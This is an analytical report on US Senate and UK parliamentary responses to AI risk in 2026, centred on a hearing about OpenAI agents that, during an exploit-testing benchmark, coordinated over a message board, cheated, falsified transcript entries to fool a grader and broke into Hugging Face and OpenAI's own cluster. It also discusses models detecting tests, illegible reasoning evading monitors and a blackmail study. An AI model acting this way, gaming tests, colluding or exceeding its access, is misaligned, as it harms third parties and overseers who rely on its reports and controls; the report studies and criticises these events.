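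Existing law also offered ways to handle these claims. Blackburn pointed out that children may not buy alcohol or enter a strip club, and Blumenthal compared chatbots to cars with faulty brakes. Age limits, warning labels and product liability need no new science, whereas a test for loss of control needs both new science and someone able to judge the result. The parties had also worked together on children's safety for years, and in 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on social media, by 91 votes to 3. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill was bipartisan too, so agreement between two senators from different parties was not enough.

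The parents' evidence had the advantage of coming from real use. Common Sense Media's testers and the Anthropic researchers who got Claude to attempt blackmail both used invented situations. But Torney testified beside families whose logs showed behaviour similar to what the testers had found, while Jack Clark had told the House in June that nobody had yet seen the blackmail outside a test. By autumn 2026, AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, and Hawley was proposing to make developers liable for such attacks, as described in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

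## US Senate, September 2026: autonomous agents after the Hugging Face intrusion

On 30 September 2026, a year after the chatbot hearing, Josh Hawley chaired a hearing on AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. Once again, an AI company had declined to attend. Hawley had invited Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI told Roll Call that it received the invitation five days before the hearing and that it had met members of Congress dozens of times in recent weeks.

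Hawley's subcommittee belongs to the Senate's homeland security committee, and he titled the hearing "Rogue AI". Five witnesses testified under oath:

| Witness | Position | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Painter | President of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities | OpenAI's agents worked together to cheat on a test and hid it |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models | Models deceive people, recognise tests and are getting harder to read |
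| Daniel Kokotajlo | Former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit | Companies may soon automate AI research and lose sight of what their systems do |
| Paul Ohm | Law professor at Georgetown University | Existing law fits AI agents badly |
| Kurt Gaudette | Senior vice president of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm | AI makes familiar attacks faster and easier |

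Hawley had opened an investigation three weeks earlier. In a letter to OpenAI, he asked 16 questions and said it was reckless of the company to keep testing after it detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He gave OpenAI until 1 October, the day after the hearing, to answer. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (ABC News, 2026) reports that other senators from both parties also sent the company questions.

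### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI intended each agent, a copy of a model working through a task, to work alone and without internet access.

Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for each other on an internal OpenAI system. They pooled their attempts to cheat, and on 11 July some of them got into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Over the following week, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. This is OpenAI's own account, from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

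OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the alarm to the intrusion on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.

In late May, one OpenAI team had already seen an agent using such a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, agents overloaded the internal system they were using. The company rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and then resumed testing. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board.

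Painter told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined the message board, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The last three figures match those from an investigation at OpenAI by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. But their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts the number of agents launched at "tens of thousands", as does Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Painter may have been counting only some of them, such as those running one model.

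The difference affects estimates of how common the behaviour was. If OpenAI launched 10,000 agents, 12% joined the message board, compared with at most 6% if it launched 20,000 or more. Neither percentage measures how likely an agent is to join when it has the chance, because many probably never came across the board. Kokotajlo also gave senators a higher figure than the investigators' 700 for the group that attacked Hugging Face, saying it was "about a thousand strong".

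### Were the agents trying to deceive people?

Hobbhahn testified that researchers already see "scheming", in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing another goal. The July incident seems to be an example. Painter said the agents found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. He called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

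The investigators' report supports him but describes a narrower deception. About 7% of the transcripts they assessed contained falsified entries, all of them small. The agents were trying to fool an automated grader, which they expected to read the transcripts and disqualify cheats. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the effort did not raise their scores. The incident is therefore good evidence that models will falsify records to pass a test. It is weaker evidence that they set out to mislead their human supervisors, though a person reading those records could also have been misled.

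The agents seem to have recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. Kokotajlo said so, and both published accounts quote agents' reasoning to that effect. Some agents refused to take part. One noted that others were breaking into Hugging Face and concluded, "clearly unethical. We won't."

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training, which rewards a model for passing tests. During one training run for the model that led the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this. In July the company gave agents trained this way some tasks that may have had no solution. They rarely gave up, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

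OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later tested the model with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. This is why the incident is better evidence of danger inside AI companies than of what ordinary users are likely to encounter. The incident also shows a gap in most of the proposals senators had heard since 2023. Altman's licence, Amodei's compulsory tests and Marcus's review of new products all focused on models that a company wanted to release, but OpenAI never intended to release the main model in this attack.

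### Can people still read what a model is thinking?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Companies can search it for signs of bad intentions. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He said that researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had found reasoning that was not entirely in English and that people could not fully understand.

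When asked how anyone could monitor such a system, he said there was no reliable solution yet. One could train another model to translate, but he called that "very brittle", presumably because nobody could check whether the translator was right.

The July incident suggests that the loss is only partial so far. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They could follow most of the agents' planning but were unsure what some passages meant. OpenAI had not run its monitors, which read this reasoning, on this test, but it estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

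That also complicates Hobbhahn's broader warning that models are improving faster than the tools for controlling them. In July OpenAI had a tool that would probably have worked and did not use it. But the company has since required the same kind of monitoring for its most capable models in training and testing, so it now depends more on reasoning that people can read. If Hobbhahn is right about the trend, that safeguard is getting weaker.

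### Models that recognise tests

Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo both warned that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Kokotajlo said that behaviour in evaluations would "soon provide almost no evidence" about behaviour in new situations. His opening statement (Kokotajlo 2026, in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*) gives no measurement of how often models detect testing.

If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, its bad results are still informative, even though its good ones mean little. The agents in July knew they were in a test and reasoned at length about how the grader worked, yet they broke into a real company.

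Kokotajlo's most important point on this subject was that the models involved had apparently undergone some alignment training, meant to make them follow their developers' intentions, and had "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests, though he did not give the scores. If he is right, the models may have recognised the tests and behaved well for that reason, or the tests may never have tested a model in this situation, stuck for days on an impossible task with hundreds of other agents offering help. Better test design could fix the second problem but perhaps not the first, and the testimony does not show which one it was.

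Hobbhahn proposed "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees and test a model throughout its development. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he also wanted developers to keep models' reasoning readable. Organisations like his would gain work and influence from a law requiring these evaluations. But embedded researchers could have examined an internal model that no product test would have reached, and they might have reported what an OpenAI team saw in May.

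### Automated AI research by 2028

Hobbhahn told senators that leading companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. Kokotajlo thought it could happen "any year now" and put the chance at about 50% by the end of 2028, 27 months after the hearing. The two forecasts are compatible, but only Kokotajlo gave a probability.

As evidence, Kokotajlo said that AI already wrote almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. He also quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who had written that he barely looked at raw code any more and struggled to engage deeply with the models' explanations. This shows how much work staff hand over to AI, but not that AI can choose a good research question or tell a real result from a misleading one, which the forecast also requires.

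He was more persuasive about how automation would affect oversight. He said people now act like managers of AI employees but would become like the board of a company made up entirely of AIs, dependent on explanations those AIs write. The investigation at OpenAI was a small example. The transcripts of what the AI systems had done were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

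No senator seems to have asked either witness how he had arrived at his date, though Kokotajlo's job is to make such forecasts.

### What outside investigators could see

Kokotajlo complained that METR could investigate only one incident and had only six days on site, although there had been "multiple rogue swarms", at least one of which had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. He compared this to investigating a worker's death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

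The METR and Redwood report confirms most of this, but does not cover the earlier incidents during training or the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The METR and Redwood report gives a slightly wider period, starting on 26 June, but says almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

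The six days are correct too, but Kokotajlo left out that OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and then invited the investigators back twice, once to address gaps they had pointed out. The investigators praised the company for sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators said a note marked any removal that was important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged considering whether their findings might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and said this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

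The two witnesses who knew most about OpenAI each had a handicap. Painter's organisation, METR, had seen the evidence but needs companies' goodwill to see more. Kokotajlo could criticise OpenAI freely, but he had left the company in 2024 and relied on what others had published. A law that gave investigators a right of access would remove Painter's handicap, because METR would no longer have to worry that its statements might affect its future access.

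Painter asked for more public disclosure of what leading models can do and of incidents involving them (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never became public. His concern had some support, as six research groups said earlier in September that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten other undisclosed websites to pass messages (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). There may be more that outsiders have not found.

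### Gaudette's more modest claim

Gaudette, the industrial cybersecurity witness, told senators that AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems, though not necessarily inventing new attack methods. This is a misuse claim, and it came with a case whose outcome was known.

Someone had used an AI system to help attack a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The system pointed the attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

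The failed attack shows that an ordinary precaution can stop an AI-assisted attacker, though a single case cannot show how often such attacks succeed. Gaudette added that many small and medium-sized American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. Some of them have probably not taken that precaution. He asked for updated laws on sharing information about cyberattacks and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack, neither of which requires Congress to take a position on scheming or superintelligence.

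### The argument about China

Most of the resistance to the witnesses came from senators who raised competition with China, the argument that had dominated Congress in 2025. Rick Scott, a Republican, said the country had to stay competitive because the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", since slower development would put America at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. The Republican Joni Ernst wanted stronger safeguards but said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause."

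Gallego thought this rested on an unlikely assumption. He said China had severely restricted the internet and social media, and asked why it would suddenly let rogue agents loose in an economy and society it controls so closely.

Gallego had a good point about products, because a government that censors chatbots will probably not let companies sell agents it cannot control. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, and a Chinese laboratory could run the same test without the public using the model. His argument therefore does little to show that China would slow its research, which was what worried Peters and Ernst.

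Ernst's objection applied to only one of the proposals. Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that to, for example, 10%. This would be a real slowdown, leaving a fifth as much computing power for that work, and the companies could use the freed capacity to serve customers or study safety. LaCasse reports that he argued the cut would also slow China's progress. That is plausible if Chinese developers rely on copying American advances, but less so if they can make their own. Liability for damage, incident reports and outside evaluators would burden the companies without requiring anyone to pause.

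No senator appears to have questioned Kokotajlo about the 10% figure or how much time it would gain. Hobbhahn's and Kokotajlo's claims about models that recognise tests also seem to have gone largely unchallenged. The panel had no witness to dispute them, such as Nvidia's William Dally, who told senators in 2023 that uncontrollable AI was science fiction. Altman might have contested some details, although his company had called the incident a "warning shot" for the world a month before Hobbhahn used the same phrase in the Senate.

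### Who should pay for an agent's attack?

Hawley told the hearing that he was not sure AI would lead to human extinction but was deeply concerned about attacks by AI agents. He said, "If you break it, you pay for it," and wanted the law to treat agents as products.

The bill he had announced the day before was narrower than the strict liability this suggests. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to people who use agents to commit crimes. Recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness.

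Ohm came closer to strict liability, proposing it for agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. He also suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, so that people could sue over attacks by AI agents. Criminal hacking laws usually require proof of intent, and Ohm pointed out that legislators had written that standard for people.

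| Rule | What a victim would have to show | Would it cover Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing state law on negligence and products | Carelessness or a defective product | Perhaps, but courts have not settled how it applies to agents |
| Hawley's bill | Reckless design or deployment | Only if OpenAI knowingly ignored the risk |
| Ohm's right to sue over hacking | That an agent carried out the attack and caused a loss | Probably |
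| Ohm's strict liability | That an agent caused serious injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure | Probably not, since the attack hurt nobody |

Under Hawley's bill, a case about Hugging Face would depend on what OpenAI knew and who knew it. A team had seen the message board in May, which supports a charge of recklessness. OpenAI says the leaders who resumed testing in July did not know about the board, and that would be its defence. Under a recklessness rule, a company could even benefit from keeping warnings from its decision-makers, unless the law treats any employee's knowledge as the company's.

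The Hugging Face case will also test existing law. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer access law. The group is seeking a court order, not money, to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Ohm expected "a lot of confusing case law" and thought a new statute would be better.

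Hawley also attacked the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, and rejected their "colluding any further". Companies might need such an exemption to agree on a slower pace of development, so his refusal leaves the government as the more likely source of limits. Kokotajlo reached a similar conclusion. He told senators that Altman, Amodei and Musk had all endorsed pacing development but had not meaningfully done it, and that the government should step in.

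### Four bills that came before the hearing

Every major federal bill connected with the hearing was public before the first witness spoke:

| Bill | Made public | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill | September 2025 | The Energy Department would test advanced AI |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | July 2026 | The government could order developers to shut down dangerous models |
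| Sanders's superintelligence bill | 23 September 2026 | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a new AI department |
| Hawley and Murphy's liability bill | 29 September 2026 | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents |

At the hearing, Richard Blumenthal asked for support for the evaluation bill, which would have the Energy Department set up a programme to test advanced AI and assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control and foreign adversaries turning a system into a weapon, but also serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market. Testers could look for the first two in a laboratory, but no test of the model would reveal damage to the labour market, which depends on how thousands of employers use a system.

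The bill was a year old by then, so the July incident cannot have inspired it, though it did make the bill's subject easier to explain. At another hearing in July, on AI and telecommunications, Senator Maria Cantwell cited the intrusion and said the federal government, including its national laboratories, should lead the testing of frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. But if Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo are right that models recognise tests, a government programme that tests finished models would miss a lot, and Hobbhahn's embedded evaluators would work better.

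The Kill Switch Act responded directly to the intrusion. Its sponsors were Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, who had asked Anthropic's Jack Clark in 2025 about AI that builds its own successors. According to Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, and would require them to report incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation. A shutdown order would have come too late in July, because OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing until they had been inside Hugging Face for about a week. The reporting duty might have helped more if it had covered what the OpenAI team saw in May.

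Senator Ashley Moody, a Republican, asked witnesses about incident reporting and transparency. Kim and Painter also wanted more disclosure, so this was probably the proposal with the widest support at the hearing. California law already required large developers to report serious incidents to the state.

### Sanders's briefing and his ban

Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private, hour-long briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The listed speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators who had worked at OpenAI. No AI company was on the list. Cotra had already given her personal view of the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

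A week later Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The briefing is unlikely to have produced the bill, since staff would normally need more than a week to draft a new department, and Sanders had already spoken of AI's "extraordinary dangers" to humanity when he announced the briefing. The briefing may still have helped him recruit support, but there is no public transcript of what the senators heard or asked.

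The bill goes much further than anything the public witnesses asked for on 30 September. Kokotajlo described superintelligence as AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. By that definition, nobody can break the ban until it is too late to matter, so its effect would depend on whether the new department could also stop the research that leads to superintelligence. Compliance with his proposal, a limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research, would be easier for an inspector to check.

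### After the hearing

Hawley now had a Democratic partner, Chris Murphy, for the liability bill, which they call the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the two had introduced it, but LaCasse described it a day later as still planned. Hawley had already announced the bill's main features, so the testimony could have affected only the details. If a later version adds strict liability for physical harm or damage to critical infrastructure, Ohm's testimony would be a likely source.

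On 29 September, the day before the hearing, President Trump met AI executives, who signed a voluntary commitment to safety practices that he called "morally binding". Kim told the hearing that voluntary commitments would not be enough and could turn out to be "empty declarations". Most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee stayed closer to the president than Hawley did.

IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* said the chance of a safety law before the November elections might be remote. No such law was enacted before the elections, and none of the four bills appears to have become law by early December.

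On 5 October Kokotajlo repeated much of his Senate testimony, this time under subpoena, to the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills from its speaker, Julie Menin. He added that OpenAI had taken days to find out what its agents were doing, which the company's own timeline confirms. He later gave evidence in London. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, told the New York council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk was.

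## UK Parliament, autumn 2026: from former employees' evidence to a call for a regulator

On 13 October 2026, eight days after he testified in New York, Daniel Kokotajlo gave evidence to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Four weeks later the committee agreed a report listing ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for a new AI law in September, mostly for different reasons. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that people must remain in control of the technology.

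Much of what the business committee recommended was already circulating before Kokotajlo testified, and the government had promised more in January 2025 than Burnham offered in November 2026. This weakens the case, based on the order of events, that the testimony led the government to act within seven weeks.

### What MPs were asking before the hearing

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Its chair asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the minister thought they were adequate.

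On 22 September the business committee, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, published letters inviting Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to appear before it. City AM called the invitations a summons in its headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026). The notice, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), lists questions that members might ask, including whether the law should require safety tests before release and whether companies would accept compulsory reporting of incidents such as deception by a model or signs that human control was failing. Both ideas are among the ten gaps in the final report, so the committee was considering them three weeks before any witness spoke.

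MPs also had reason to worry about the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. In September the government was still pointing to the Institute's successes. *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* (Lloyd, 2026) quoted a statement that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) then described reports that the Institute would not be able to test the two companies' next models. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

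Both accounts can be true, because companies decide case by case whether to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but point out that it cannot legally compel a company to share a model. MPs identified the same weakness in 2024.

### What the former insiders told MPs

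The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels of witnesses. Kokotajlo appeared on the first with Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, who had co-founded Guidelight AI Standards. The other two witnesses were Aengus Lynch, who led the 2025 study in which AI models from several companies attempted blackmail in tests, and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution, previously chief scientist of the AI Security Institute.

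Kokotajlo told MPs that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high", as Koopman (2026) reports in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*. He said companies were building increasingly powerful models without knowing how to control them. Checking his judgement about how much risk companies accept would require knowing how large the risk is, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

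Kokotajlo's evidence about OpenAI's conduct was stronger. He said he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public, and that the company had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts. Adler said people inside OpenAI had resisted calling its technology "dangerous". Emails or drafts could confirm such claims, and a select committee can request them. But both men left in 2024, and Adler acknowledged that the culture might have changed since then.

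Evidence from someone who had left more recently might have helped. *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026) reported in September that Parliament had invited Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic that month. He was not on the witness list for 13 October.

According to City AM's summary of the hearing, a former OpenAI researcher told MPs that an Anthropic employee put the chance of AI plotting against humanity at 5%. The summary does not name the employee, give a period for the forecast, or specify whether the 5% includes plots that fail. Kokotajlo's own forecast about automated AI research, given to the US Senate two weeks earlier, was specific enough to check later.

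MPs could compare these views with a neutral briefing that the House of Commons Library had published the day before. The briefing, Rough (2026), *AI safety*, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

### What the companies and officials said

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all sent policy staff, though OpenAI had not attended the Washington hearing two weeks earlier. Tom Duff Gordon spoke for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind, Rob Sherman for Meta and Lord Booth-Smith for Anthropic. Booth-Smith had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak's government negotiated voluntary access to models around the 2023 Bletchley summit, so he knew that arrangement from both the government's side and a company's.

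The committee put the first panel's evidence to them immediately, an improvement on the Senate's 2024 hearing with OpenAI insiders, where nobody from the company was present to answer. The next day, Byrne said in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that the session had revealed "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe".

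That is the chair's verdict, and Byrne wanted new rules. It suggests that the companies contradicted one another about regulation, but leaves unclear which of them would accept compulsory tests or incident reports. Disagreement would not be surprising, because a company that publishes its models' weights has more to lose from a rule on irreversible releases than one that keeps them private. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares in a public listing that Lloyd reported could value it at $2 trillion, and investors would want to know what regulation might cost.

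The last panel consisted of Henry de Zoete, a director of the AI Security Institute, and two senior civil servants, Cat Little of the Cabinet Office and Alexandra Jones of the business department. Byrne reported their "admission" that the government had still not decided how or when it would act. He was probably right, because Narayan (2026) had told him much the same in a letter of 23 September. The letter said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which could mean anything from a new law to no action.

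### The ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November, 36 days after the hearing. The 2022–24 Commons inquiry into AI had taken about 19 months. The report begins with the economy, citing OECD estimates that AI could raise labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The committee translates the top of that range into as much as £38 billion of extra output annually. The same arithmetic gives about £12 billion at the bottom.

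The committee argues that Britain will not get these gains unless people trust AI, and that recent incidents have damaged trust. Evidence from the minister Blair McDougall gives this some support. He told the committee in July that businesses' use of AI was widespread but often shallow, partly because people were unsure how far to go with it (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). But he also mentioned confusion about a market that changes every few months, and safety law would not fix that.

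The table pairs each gap with the closest evidence or question from before the report. The matches are based on subject, which is a weaker link than a citation.

| Gap | Closest earlier evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Kokotajlo on the industry's tolerance for risk |
| 2. No legal power to get access to models | September's reports that companies might withhold models |
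| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Adler on OpenAI's reluctance to call its technology dangerous |
| 4. Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | The Hugging Face intrusion |
| 5. No requirement for safety evidence before release | The committee's own question of 22 September |
| 6. No compulsory incident reporting | The science committee's letter of 4 September |
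| 7. No power to restrict or halt deployment | A parliamentary question of January 2026 |
| 8. Weak safeguards for irreversible release | The spread of Chinese models with downloadable weights |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | The human rights committee's report of September |
| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | Kokotajlo and Adler on pressure inside OpenAI |

The October testimony is the most likely source of the tenth gap, because the witnesses described the problem from experience. But Grassley's bill in the US Senate and California's law had already dealt with whistleblowers at AI companies.

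The seventh gap has a clearer history. In January 2026 the science department received a question about how ministers could stop the release of a model that the Institute thought might help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a written answer, Narayan replied that AI should be regulated "at the point of use" and cited sector-specific laws. That approach works for a hospital's diagnostic software because a health regulator already oversees the hospital, but no regulator oversees a person who uses a chatbot to plan an attack, so regulation at the point of use comes too late.

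The second gap is older still. In a 2025 briefing, the campaign group ControlAI asked for the Institute to become an independent regulator with enforcement powers. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* reports that in July 2026 a research group proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. The committee therefore had a proposed remedy for this gap before it invited anyone.

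### What the footnotes reveal

A few citations show more directly where the committee got its claims. It states as its own view that frontier AI is advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks, citing answers to questions 6, 7, 13, 16 and 23 in a footnote. The footnote doesn't name the hearing, but it was presumably the one on 13 October, because the committee gave a title and date when it cited an older session. Questions that early would have gone to the first panel, which consisted of Kokotajlo, Lynch, Adler and Irving.

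If so, a claim by critics of the industry became a committee's finding in about a month, which puts it at the third stage of uptake. The companies and officials testified later in the afternoon, so the footnote would cite none of their answers. The finding could still be right, but it would rest on the panel most likely to agree with it.

This reading is somewhat uncertain because another footnote cites questions 195 to 199, again without naming the hearing. Those numbers match the ministers' session in July, when Narayan explained Britain's plans for growth through AI, and the footnoted sentence is about AI's benefits. They could also come from the October session, if it ran to that many questions.

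The older session that the committee did name was held on 14 April by the Business and Trade Committee, as it was then called. The first witnesses were Neil Lawrence and Wendy Hall. In 2023 Lawrence had warned the Lords about regulatory capture, and Hall had complained that the government was too narrowly focused on safety. Three years later, the business committee cited the April session to support its view that Britain had a chance to lead the world in exporting AI assurance, meaning services that test and certify AI systems. The questions it cited were probably put to Lawrence and Hall. Treating safety as a possible export industry made the subject easier to fit into a report about growth.

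The committee took its warning about biological weapons not from hearing testimony but from the annual speech that Sir Ken McCallum, head of MI5, gave on the day of the hearing. By the committee's account, he described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. Evidence of interest is weaker than evidence of capability, but MI5 is well placed to detect such interest, and former AI company staff are not.

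### What the committee left out

The examples in the committee's summary are agents that broke out of tests, entered government systems and got round safeguards. The summary gives no probability of catastrophe, does not repeat the 5% estimate or the phrase "catastrophically high", and does not mention superintelligence or extinction. The opening chapter lists loss of control alongside misuse and cyberattacks.

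An anonymous, secondhand estimate would have been easy to attack, and none of the ten gaps depends on it. A government that wanted incident reports would want them whether the chance of disaster was 5% or 0.05%.

But the first gap concerns risk thresholds, which do require a view on likelihood. The Lords tried to give one in 2024, when they said it was "almost certain" that existential risk would not arrive within three years. The business committee left the question of acceptable risk to ministers, who are accountable to Parliament. This is defensible in a democracy, but ministers will now have to supply the numbers that the committee avoided giving.

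The committee also acknowledged that most advanced models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. It expected cheap Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, to spread through the British economy. A British power to halt deployment could stop a company from selling a model in the UK but would do very little about copies users had already downloaded, so the committee also wanted an international convention on AI safety.

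### The human rights committee's different starting point

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) came out on 14 September, a month before the business committee's session, and contains 20 recommendations. It describes risks to prisoners whom software profiles in ways that fall disproportionately on Black and minority ethnic people, workers whom software flags for discipline without good reason, and women and girls whose faces appear in sexual deepfakes. It also describes how police and shops may scan people's faces in public without consent.

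These harms come from systems already in use, so none of them depends on a forecast. The committee focused on the rights to equality, privacy, and an effective remedy when a person's rights are breached.

A worker whose employer's software marks her as a likely thief may not know that AI was involved. If she finds out, she faces the same difficulty in proving fault as the victims discussed in the EU's liability debate. The software supplier's contract may also leave her employer with the liability.

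The committee thought responsibility should fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm, and it criticised large developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. In 2023, IBM had asked US senators for nearly the opposite, wanting the rules on chatbots to apply to the companies that deploy them. The committee's view is stronger for faults in a model's design than for cases where an employer uses a sound system for a purpose its developer warned against, so a fair law would need to place duties on both developers and the organisations that use their systems.

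*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's recommendations include due diligence duties for developers as well as deployers. The committee also wants to ban emotion inference, in which software is said to read people's feelings from signs such as their faces or voices.

### Two ideas of a regulator

The human rights committee complained that many regulators each deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the committee called for an oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the whole AI supply chain. In its summary, the business committee asks mainly for powers and does not name the body that should hold them.

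| | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Business committee |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Discrimination, loss of privacy, no remedy | Frontier models outpacing safeguards |
| Who would face new duties | Developers and deployers | Mainly developers |
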